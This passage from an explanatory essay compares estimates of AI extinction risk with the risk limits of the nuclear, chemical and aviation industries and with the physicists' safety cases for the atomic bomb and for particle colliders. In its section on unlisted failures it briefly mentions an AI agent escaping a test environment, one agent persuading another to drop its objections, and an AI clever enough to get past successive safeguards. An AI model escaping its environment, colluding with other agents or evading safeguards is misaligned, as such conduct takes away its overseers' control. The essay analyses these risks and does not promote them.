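The bound is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred years without an event make a yearly probability above 3% implausible, but 2% and zero are both consistent with that record.

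For a handful of years 3/n is too crude, and can even exceed 100%, so the table solves the equation exactly.

| Record without human extinction | Years | Upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters since the appearance of *Homo sapiens* | at least 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 3.6% |
| AI since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 53% |
| AI agents known to have broken into real companies | 1 | 95% |

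Four years of chatbot use without human extinction rule out almost none of the existing estimates of extinction risk from AI. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would match air pollution in expected deaths, and ruling it out would take about 3,000 years without an extinction.

Even the 53% overstates what the record shows, because the formula assumes a constant risk and the chatbots of 2022 were not capable of a takeover. Nobody is known to have built superintelligence, so for it n is zero and the record sets no limit on the risk.

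Another problem is that nobody can observe their own extinction, so every generation will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was high or low. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) examined this problem for natural disasters and concluded that the yearly risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. This limit is weaker than the one in the table but still useful. They could draw on 200,000 years of history and check the result against the survival of related species.

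Engineers can often make up for a short record by combining data from many sites. If a thousand similar chemical plants run for three years without a particular kind of accident, those 3,000 plant-years are enough to estimate its risk at below about 1 in 1,000 per plant per year. There is only one humanity, so each year adds only one year of evidence about extinction.

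## How dangerous industries calculate rare disasters and what risk they may run

Engineers can pool records from a thousand chemical plants, but some accidents are too rare to appear even in those records, and a new design has no record. In these cases they use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the smaller failures that would cause it.

The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, made the method famous. The 1957 study behind the Price-Anderson Act had described a terrible reactor accident without calculating how likely it was. Rasmussen's team tried to fill that gap for two American plants. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex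 engineered system. In outline, an analyst goes through five steps:

1. List the faults that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each one happens.
2. Draw an event tree for each fault. It runs forward in time and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails.
3. Draw a fault tree for each safety system. It starts from the failure of the system and works backward to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.
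4. Fill in the probabilities, from maintenance records where possible, and multiply along each path that ends in a melted core.
5. Add up the paths, then estimate how much radiation each would release and how many people it would kill.

### A small fault tree

In a hypothetical plant, the main cooling pump stops unexpectedly about once in 100 years. The plant has two backup pumps, and either one is enough to keep the reactor cool.

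A backup pump fails if its motor doesn't start, which has a probability of 0.006, or if a valve sticks, which has a probability of 0.004. Engineers call this an OR gate, because either failure is enough. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − 0.006) × (1 − 0.004) ≈ 0.01

The core overheats only if the main pump stops and both backups fail. This is an AND gate, so the probabilities multiply:

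0.01 a year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year, or 1 in a million

In a million years of operation, the main pump would stop 10,000 times. The first backup would fail on 100 of those occasions, and the second would fail on one of the 100.

Nobody has to watch a plant for a million years to get this number. A few thousand test starts of similar pumps would do, provided that the pumps fail independently of each other. Often they don't. A flood could drown both, or a technician could make the same mistake on each. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that a shared cause disables both backups when the plant needs them. Then

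chance that both fail = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

and the chance of overheating rises to 0.000011 a year, or about 1 in 91,000. A cause that operates only once in 1,000 demands has made the accident eleven times as likely.

Adding a third backup pump would reduce the risk by only 9% if the same flood could disable all three. Moving one of the two existing pumps to higher ground could reduce it much more, because a single flood would be less likely to disable both.

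This problem arose in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama the same year the *Reactor Safety Study* came out. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to some insulation. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, including cables for safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Operators managed to keep the reactor cool with other equipment.

### How well the calculations have held up

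Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary drew a lot of criticism for comparing the danger from a hundred reactors with the danger from meteorites. A review panel concluded in 1978 that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted.

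According to the NRC, both major investigations of the accident recommended using the method more widely. In 1991 the commission published an improved study of five American plants, which it regards as a turning point in how it regulates.

Operating experience now allows a rough check on the 1975 figure. Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had severe core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, or about one per 6,700 if the three at Fukushima count as a single accident. The 1975 estimate was therefore too low by a factor of three to five, if it can fairly be applied to the whole world. It may not be, since Chernobyl had a very different design from the American plants in the study.

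At Fukushima the shared cause was a tsunami, which flooded nearly all the backup generators. The engineers knew that generators could fail, but they had underestimated the size of the wave.

An error of a factor of three to five is serious for people who live near a reactor, but it is small compared with the disagreement about AI. Hubinger's lower bound for the probability of extinction is more than 200 times the superforecasters' estimate when both are converted to yearly figures.

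### What risk a regulator allows

Britain has some of the clearest numerical limits. Its Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. An operator whose risk is tolerable must keep reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. HSE's guidance calls this making the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

HSE considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000 per year. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable for both groups.

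*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), draft guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses thresholds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for the risk that any one person, on or off the site, dies from a radiation accident. If the risk is above 1 in 10,000, the operator can expect close attention and possibly a shutdown. Inspectors should stop asking for improvements if the risk is below 1 in a million, provided the estimate is credible.

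ONR has a stricter standard for accidents that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually through cancer. The total probability of such accidents at a site should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and inspectors stop pressing for improvements at 1 in 10 million. For chemical plants and other major industrial sites, HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

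The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines its safety goals relative to other dangers. It wants the average person near a plant to have a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. When the NRC adopted this goal in the 1980s, about 1 in 2,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal was a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. A matching goal is to keep the risk of cancer death from the plant's operation to no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes. The NRC says these are goals, not limits.

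American regulators also measure how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged, without counting the harm that follows. According to an NRC staff paper, NRC (2000), an advisory committee wanted to make a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a fundamental goal. The commission declined to make preventing core damage a fundamental goal, but engineers still use the number, per reactor-year, as a benchmark.

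Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States require each system failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour. They derived this limit from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems, and divided that risk among an assumed 100 types of catastrophic failure. The rules also require that no single failure, however improbable, can destroy the aircraft.

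| What the limit or goal covers | Upper level | Level at which scrutiny eases | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, Britain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | person per year |
| Death of a member of the public, Britain | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | person per year |
| Nuclear accident that kills 100 or more, Britain | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | site per year |
| Industrial accident that kills 50 or more, Britain | 1 in 5,000 | not given | site per year |
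| Prompt death from a reactor accident, United States | about 1 in 2 million (a goal) | not given | person per year |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | 1 in 1 billion | not given | flight hour, for each type of failure |

Aviation's limit of one in a billion is per flight hour for each type of catastrophic failure, while the nuclear limits are per year. This makes the aviation limit less strict than it looks in comparison. An airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year and had 100 types of catastrophic failure, each exactly at the limit, would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of being destroyed each year.

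### Where the limits come from

Nobody can prove by calculation that 1 in 10,000 is the right limit. HSE chose 1 in a million as broadly acceptable because it is very small compared with the ordinary risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. The limit for accidents that kill 50 people comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where government ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to a group of industrial installations to be just tolerable. HSE turned that political decision into a general guideline.

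HSE wrote in 2001 that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite", since risks in most British industries are well below them. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, compared with a limit of 1 in 1,000. The limits on large accidents have been harder to meet. By 2009 HSE had estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded its criterion for an accident that could harm 50 or more people.

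HSE explained in a document on nuclear risk that it does not hold every industry to exactly the same limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticized an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define tolerable risk. Ministers promised to convene an expert panel, according to a statement on the UK Parliament website. ONR (2026) said in its consultation on the new nuclear guidance that it would update its risk framework after the panel reports.

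### Stricter limits for larger accidents

The limit on how often an accident may happen can become stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, or faster than that. If an accident that kills 50 people is just tolerable at a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. A proportional limit keeps that toll constant, so it would allow an accident that kills 5,000 people once in 500,000 years.

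The Netherlands has used a guideline for hazardous installations under which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. It sets the maximum chance at 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten or more people, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. This reflects the view that one disaster that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

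If these rules were extended to eight billion deaths, the proportional rule would allow a chance of extinction of about 1 in 800 billion a year, and the Dutch rule less than 1 in 10 billion trillion. Nobody could ever show that an activity met either limit. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may be invalid even for a burst dam. Arthur Compton's limit for the first atomic bomb, roughly three in a million, was much looser than either extended limit.

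### AI estimates beside the limits

Hubinger's lower bound of 10% in ten years, or about 1.05% a year for each person, is roughly 100 times the level HSE considers unacceptable for the public and about 10,000 times the level it considers broadly acceptable.

The table does the same for other estimates of extinction from AI. It also compares them with ONR's upper level for accidents that kill 100 or more people, because extinction would fall in that category.

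| Estimate | Average risk per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 | Compared with 1 in 1 million | Compared with 1 in 100,000 (100 or more deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, more than 10% in 10 years | at least 1.05% | 105 times | 10,500 times | 1,050 times |
| Hinton, 10% in 20 years | 0.53% | 53 times | 5,300 times | 530 times |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | 4 times | 390 times | 39 times |
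| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.0049% | half | 49 times | 5 times |

The superforecasters were the skeptics in that tournament, but their estimate would still put AI well above the level at which a nuclear inspector stops asking for improvements. Their estimate is also about five times the upper level for a reactor accident that kills 100 people. An annual risk below 1 in a million corresponds to a chance of extinction by 2100 below about 1 in 13,000. Many people do think the chance is that low, and some think it is practically zero.

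Averaging AI risk over a decade may hide much higher risk in some years. Operators sometimes need to run a higher risk for a while, for example to repair a damaged plant, and ONR doesn't let them justify this solely by averaging the risk over a longer period. If Hubinger's 10% all fell in the last two years of the decade, the risk in each of those years would be about 500 times the unacceptable level.

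HSE does take benefits into account. It notes that electricity kills some people each year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life support machines. Many AI researchers hope that AI will cure diseases. But at Hubinger's lower bound, AI would roughly double the ordinary 1 in 100 yearly risk of death, so it would have to eliminate almost every other cause of death to make up for that within the same years.

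### What is wrong with the comparison

These multiples compare a personal judgment with limits designed for calculated frequencies. A reactor operator who reports a risk of 1 in 100,000 has to show the fault trees, the pump records and the assumptions about wind and weather. If the calculation leaves out floods, an inspector can notice and send it back. Hubinger's estimate and the superforecasters' medians have no such parts to inspect, although the forecasters did write down their reasons.

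The difference is partly one of degree, because both kinds of estimate use judgment. Estimates of extinction risk from AI rely on it almost entirely. Risk assessments for reactors use it especially for human error and very large earthquakes, but they also use thousands of measured failure rates, and an analyst can change one input to see how much it affects the result.

ONR wants operators to use best estimates when they compare their risks with its limits, because the framework drew on real industrial data. A figure raised out of caution or to attract attention would not qualify. The limits apply to particular sites and industries under a regulator's supervision. They help the regulator decide where to focus, but have no legal force of their own.

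Someone who sincerely believes the 10% figure must think AI is far more dangerous than any nuclear plant Britain would license, and calling the two dangers "comparable" would badly understate that view. But the 100-fold excess isn't a measurement, so it doesn't show that AI breaks British safety limits.

Weak estimates of the risk from AI don't automatically favor its developers. In Britain, operating a nuclear installation requires a license, and the license requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe. An operator could not get permission by saying that the risk of disaster was unknown and that critics had no good numbers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a more rigorous demonstration of safety when knowledge of a risk is uncertain.

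### Attempts to calculate the risk from AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the industrial methods might apply to AI. It defines risk modeling as building scenarios that connect a hazard to a harm, then estimating each scenario's likelihood and severity. Most public work on AI does only part of this. Companies measure what a model can do, and their capability thresholds rely on the results, but Touzet and colleagues point out that these test scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. A model that scores 90% on a biology test might be almost harmless or extremely dangerous, depending on who can use it and what else an attacker needs.

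Jackson and colleagues describe a six-step method for estimating the risk from an AI model, which Murray and colleagues published in 2025. An analyst picks a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a small company with ransomware, breaks it into stages, and estimates the baseline risk from past incidents. Experts then estimate how much a model with a given test score would raise the chance of each stage, and a computer simulation combines their uncertain estimates into a range for the yearly damage.

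In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to use this approach to set common thresholds for the leading companies. To calculate the marginal risk of attacks that people carry out with AI's help, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract what that product would be without AI.

They could roughly fill in the formula for cyberattacks. Their baseline was $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They measured the ability of AI models on a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. No model released before 2026 had completed it, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed it in six of ten attempts. They estimated that public access to a model this capable would add about $68 billion in damage a year.

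That figure is more an illustration than a forecast. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and assumed that AI gives defenders no extra help. Nearly three-quarters of the added damage comes from phishing and other common crimes, where defenders already use AI heavily. If better defense prevented 75% of that damage, the total would drop to about $31 billion. Critics can dispute the calculation's individual inputs, which they can't do with a bare p(doom). But it covers only financial damage and doesn't estimate deaths or the risk of extinction.

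### Biological weapons and automated research

The same team made much less progress with biological weapons. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and found the evidence "too thin to support a quantitative floor". Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that there is no useful count of attempts, no observed success rate for completing all six stages and no typical death toll. Experts would have to estimate all three terms in the formula by imagining attacks that have not happened.

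Tests of AI assistance have been inconclusive. RAND researchers found in 2024 that access to the chatbots of the time made no statistically significant difference to the quality of attack plans. In Anthropic's later trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as those without it, and participants with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and Anterola and colleagues caution that these changes may be noise.

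If a would-be attacker has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a 1% chance of completing a difficult laboratory stage, perfect planning advice only doubles the overall chance of success. Help with the laboratory stage could raise it up to a hundredfold. Tests that mostly measure knowledge therefore reveal little about the total risk while the physical work remains hard. Anterola and colleagues think AI tools and automated laboratories are already making that work easier.

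A chain can also make an attack look harder than it is when it leaves out some of the ways to complete a stage. If an attacker has three independent ways to complete one, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. An analyst who considered only one way would underestimate the risk of the whole attack by a factor of 2.7.

The team did not try to model the harm from AI that automates AI research. They judged this "not currently feasible" because such automation is unprecedented. Instead, they proposed a threshold based on speed, which a model would cross if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for three months. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before would fall well short of that, though METR may have measured progress differently. The threshold marks when faster research becomes a concern but doesn't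 measure how likely it is to end in disaster.

This leaves loss of control, the route that most extinction warnings are about, with the least developed calculations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) reviews each stage of managing AI risk and lists unsolved problems instead of proposing solutions. Some exist because scientists disagree, others because AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management, and others because companies fail to do what everyone agrees they should. More research will mainly help with the scientific disagreements, while companies could fix many of their own failures now.

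### Failures that nobody has listed

A probabilistic risk assessment adds up the probabilities of the accidents on the analyst's list. It in effect gives any missing accident a probability of zero. Suppose the listed accidents at a plant have a total probability of 1 in a million per year, and an accident that nobody thought of has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. The true risk is then about 1,000 times the calculated risk, and more precise data on the listed accidents would not reveal the error.

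Reactor analysts have this problem too, but they can reduce it. A reactor has a fixed set of parts and one main job, and its designers know what each valve is for. Decades of near misses have also helped analysts list many failures they had overlooked.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this condition fails for the most capable AI systems, which can do many kinds of work in settings their developers do not control. A new model may also be able to do things its predecessor could not. An analyst drawing a fault tree for OpenAI's hacking tests in early 2026 might well have included an escape from the test environment, but would have been less likely to include one agent persuading another to drop its objections.

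Even a complete list would not show how its items depend on one another. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk are built on the assumption that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Checking is laborious because any two inputs might be linked, so a model with five inputs has 10 pairs to check and one with ten inputs has 45.

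The assumption that safeguards fail independently is especially doubtful for loss of control. An AI system clever enough to get past one safeguard may well be clever enough to get past the next, whereas in the small fault tree above, the first pump's failure did not make the second more likely to fail. Suppose the system gets past the first safeguard 1 time in 100 and, when it does, gets past the second half the time. The chance that both fail is then 1 in 200. Treating them as independent, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, would give 1 in 10,000. The system's ability is a shared cause of both failures, and developers are working hard to increase it.

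Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, can represent such links. But they require many probabilities, since a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 conditional probabilities. Standard networks also can't contain loops. Recursive self-improvement is a loop, so an analyst would have to split it into successive generations of AI and estimate the probabilities for each.

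Wisakanto and colleagues aim to make the list more systematically. In their approach, an analyst goes through a system's abilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect, and asks what could go wrong with each. This should catch failures that an analyst starting from well-known disaster scenarios would miss, but it can't prove that nothing is missing. The analyst then estimates risk in bands rather than exact probabilities and writes down the assumptions.

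Older industries don't rely on probabilities alone to guard against their worst accidents. Aviation rules forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however small the calculated chance of that failure. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to show that a large release of radiation is physically impossible or extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence. It also lets inspectors focus on the hazard when they don't know the risk well.

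Touzet and colleagues found that all five sectors they examined, including finance and submarines, combine firm guarantees with probabilities, and they want AI developers to do the same. The guarantees are the difficult part, because nobody can yet prove what a large AI model will do in the way an engineer can prove that a tank holding one tonne of chlorine will not release ten.

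## Physicists who calculated whether their work could end the world

At least twice, physicists have had to work out whether their own project could kill everyone. Both times they could use well-tested laws of nature and look for natural events that resembled the experiment.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the surrounding air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb's heat started enough of these reactions, they might heat the neighboring air and start more, until fusion had spread through the whole atmosphere.

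Robert Oppenheimer traveled by train to discuss the question with his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did a calculation. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalls that he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a detailed argument in a classified report in 1946, the year after the first test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that a fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Fusion supplies the energy, but it releases at most 17.7 million electronvolts per pair of nitrogen nuclei, about a tenth of what splitting a uranium nucleus releases. The region loses energy because fast nuclei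 pass some of theirs to the surrounding electrons, which heat up and give off X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes instead of heating the air next to the fire.

The three physicists found that the energy lost was always greater than the energy gained. Nobody had yet measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made pessimistic assumptions. In one version, they assumed that nuclei react every time they touch. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose, but it became worryingly small only at temperatures that would have required bombs far larger than any then planned.

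They were less certain in their conclusion. Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they mentioned a "distant probability" of some more complicated kind of burning, and recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reactions and found fusion less likely than assumed in the report.

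Bethe (1946) also used the stars as evidence. He put the temperature of air or water near a bomb at about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the center of an ordinary star. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, and even at 20 million degrees those elements react far too slowly to explode. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because physicists had calculated the temperatures inside stars rather than measured them.

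### Compton's three in a million

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth was more than about three in a million, and calculations had put it slightly lower. He told her it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

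Bethe disputed this. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 2000 he instead told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced three in a million. But Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and apparently never corrected it. The figure is therefore fairly good evidence of how much danger Compton would have accepted, though poor evidence of how dangerous the test was. There were 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, so his limit amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. He set it during a war, when he feared that Germany might build the bomb first.

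### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

The second scare began in 1999 with news stories suggesting that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might destroy the Earth. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start up the collider, and the laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to investigate.

RHIC smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The physicists looked most closely at whether it would make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet were stable and had a negative charge, it would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes the possible result as a ball about 100 meters in radius with roughly the mass of the Earth.

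Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions for such a disaster in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* and considered each unlikely. One condition is that a collision must produce a small strangelet. Strangelets are cold by the standards of nuclear physics, so making one in such a hot collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

They also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include iron nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop these nuclei, so they hit iron in its soil. About 10^28 such collisions have happened over the Moon's lifetime without turning it into strange matter. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years.

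Most strangelets made on the Moon would break up before coming to rest. To allow for this, Jaffe and colleagues counted only one collision in a million, which leaves 10^22. If more than about one collision in 10^22 produced a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would probably be gone. The chance of a disaster at RHIC is then at most about

2 × 10^11 / 10^22 = 2 × 10^−11, or 1 in 50 billion

Kent points out that a risk exactly at this bound would still leave the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. Requiring 95% confidence, as in the earlier calculations from clean records, would make the bound three times as high.

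A bigger problem is that cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon differ from those at RHIC. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, so the debris flies onward at high speed and a strangelet would probably hit other nuclei. RHIC's two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost motionless. If strangelets formed only in that way, the Moon's survival would put no useful limit on the risk.

Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into gas clouds, become part of new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be extremely rare. This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to endanger the Earth but decay before a star could form around it.

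The limits are weaker for natural collisions that more closely match RHIC's. The last column multiplies each limit by a world population of six billion.

| Evidence | Upper limit over RHIC's ten years | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron nuclei at lower energies | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, nuclei as heavy as gold at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
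| Moon, iron nuclei at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, nuclei as heavy as gold at RHIC's energy | no useful limit | not applicable |

These are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero. Jaffe and colleagues based their case for safety mainly on the theory.

### Kent's criticism

Kent accepted that there were good arguments for thinking RHIC harmless, but he objected to the level of risk the physicists had been willing to call safe. Dar and colleagues described their limit of 1 in 50 million as "safe and stringent", although a risk at that limit would mean 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders, and that risking everyone's lives is at least as bad as causing the same expected number of deaths with certainty.

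Dar and colleagues also concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were exactly at their limit, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

The first version of the Brookhaven report described a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, its authors removed the phrase and declined to say what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the original text.

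Kent derived a much stricter limit from British guidelines on nuclear waste, which used the same threshold as HSE, 1 in a million per year. The accidents they covered would typically kill fewer than ten people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so he divided the threshold by a billion and concluded that the acceptable risk of extinction must be well below 10^−15 a year. Counting future generations lowered this to 10^−22.

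It is hard to see how anyone could show that an experiment met either limit. Some officials involved in collider policy had discussed a looser test, which would permit an artificial extinction risk smaller than the risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion per year. Kent replied that the fact that everyone dies eventually would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. More practically, he suggested agreeing on a limit well before an experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it.

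### When the safety argument may be wrong

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced similar questions about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), this time mostly about microscopic black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs on Earth. They did not rely on that alone:

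1. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC could not make black holes at all. Some speculative theories with extra dimensions allow it, but the black holes should then decay almost at once.
2. If they didn't decay, most would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and billions of them would have accumulated inside the Earth and the Sun without any visible effect.
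3. If they were somehow both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have trapped the ones that cosmic rays made. Any kind that could quickly destroy the Earth would have destroyed those stars as well.

Ellis and colleagues saw "no conceivable danger". Four of the five worked at CERN, so they were not the disinterested experts Kent wanted. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, later spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

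That number is far smaller than the chance that a group of good physicists has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take such mistakes into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

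P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, and the chance that its argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The formula also needs the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for that too:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001

The risk is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the original calculation would hardly change the total. A second, independent argument could reduce it greatly.

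The result depends heavily on the third number, which is the hardest to estimate. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument were only 1 in a million, the total would be about 2 in a billion.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal examined its papers as closely as the top journals do. The designers of the bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

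The safety case for RHIC was also flawed because it ignored the fact that nobody can observe their own extinction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

### Applying these standards to AI

Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% is more than 33,000 times Compton's limit, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is more than 1,200 times it. Unlike Compton, who was stating how much risk he would accept, Hubinger was warning of a risk he fears. AI Impacts found few attempts to set a limit on acceptable risk from AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his own limit "might be as high as" 2% in return for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions.

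The physicists also had much better evidence than people who forecast superintelligence. Bethe trusted his calculation partly because nuclei near a bomb have less energy than those in ordinary laboratory experiments. He advised caution about extrapolating to higher energies, where he expected new phenomena. Forecasters of superintelligence extrapolate in that riskier direction, from existing systems to more capable ones, and they have no theory as well tested as quantum mechanics. They also have no evidence like the Moon's survival, because no superintelligence is known to have existed.

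In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require seawater with 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it actually has. It would also require a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the largest ever exploded. RAND's list of what an AI system would need to cause extinction doesn't include comparable numbers.

The formula has a different effect when the starting estimate is high. If an argument implies a 10% risk and has an even chance of being wrong, the total risk is still at least 5%. To get down to Compton's limit, someone would have to be at least 99.997% sure that the argument was wrong. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the objection that taking tiny probabilities seriously would forbid almost everything, and notes that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". But the formula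 does not measure how far the argument behind the 10% can be trusted.

Biologists in the 1970s were in a position more like that of AI developers. They feared that combining DNA from different organisms might create a dangerous germ, and they had no theory or data for calculating the odds. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg asked for a halt to some of these experiments. Researchers complied, and at a conference the following year they agreed to resume most of the work under strict rules. The work turned out to be mostly safe. Berg said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks, but that without data "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach."

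## The objection that extinction warnings are overstated

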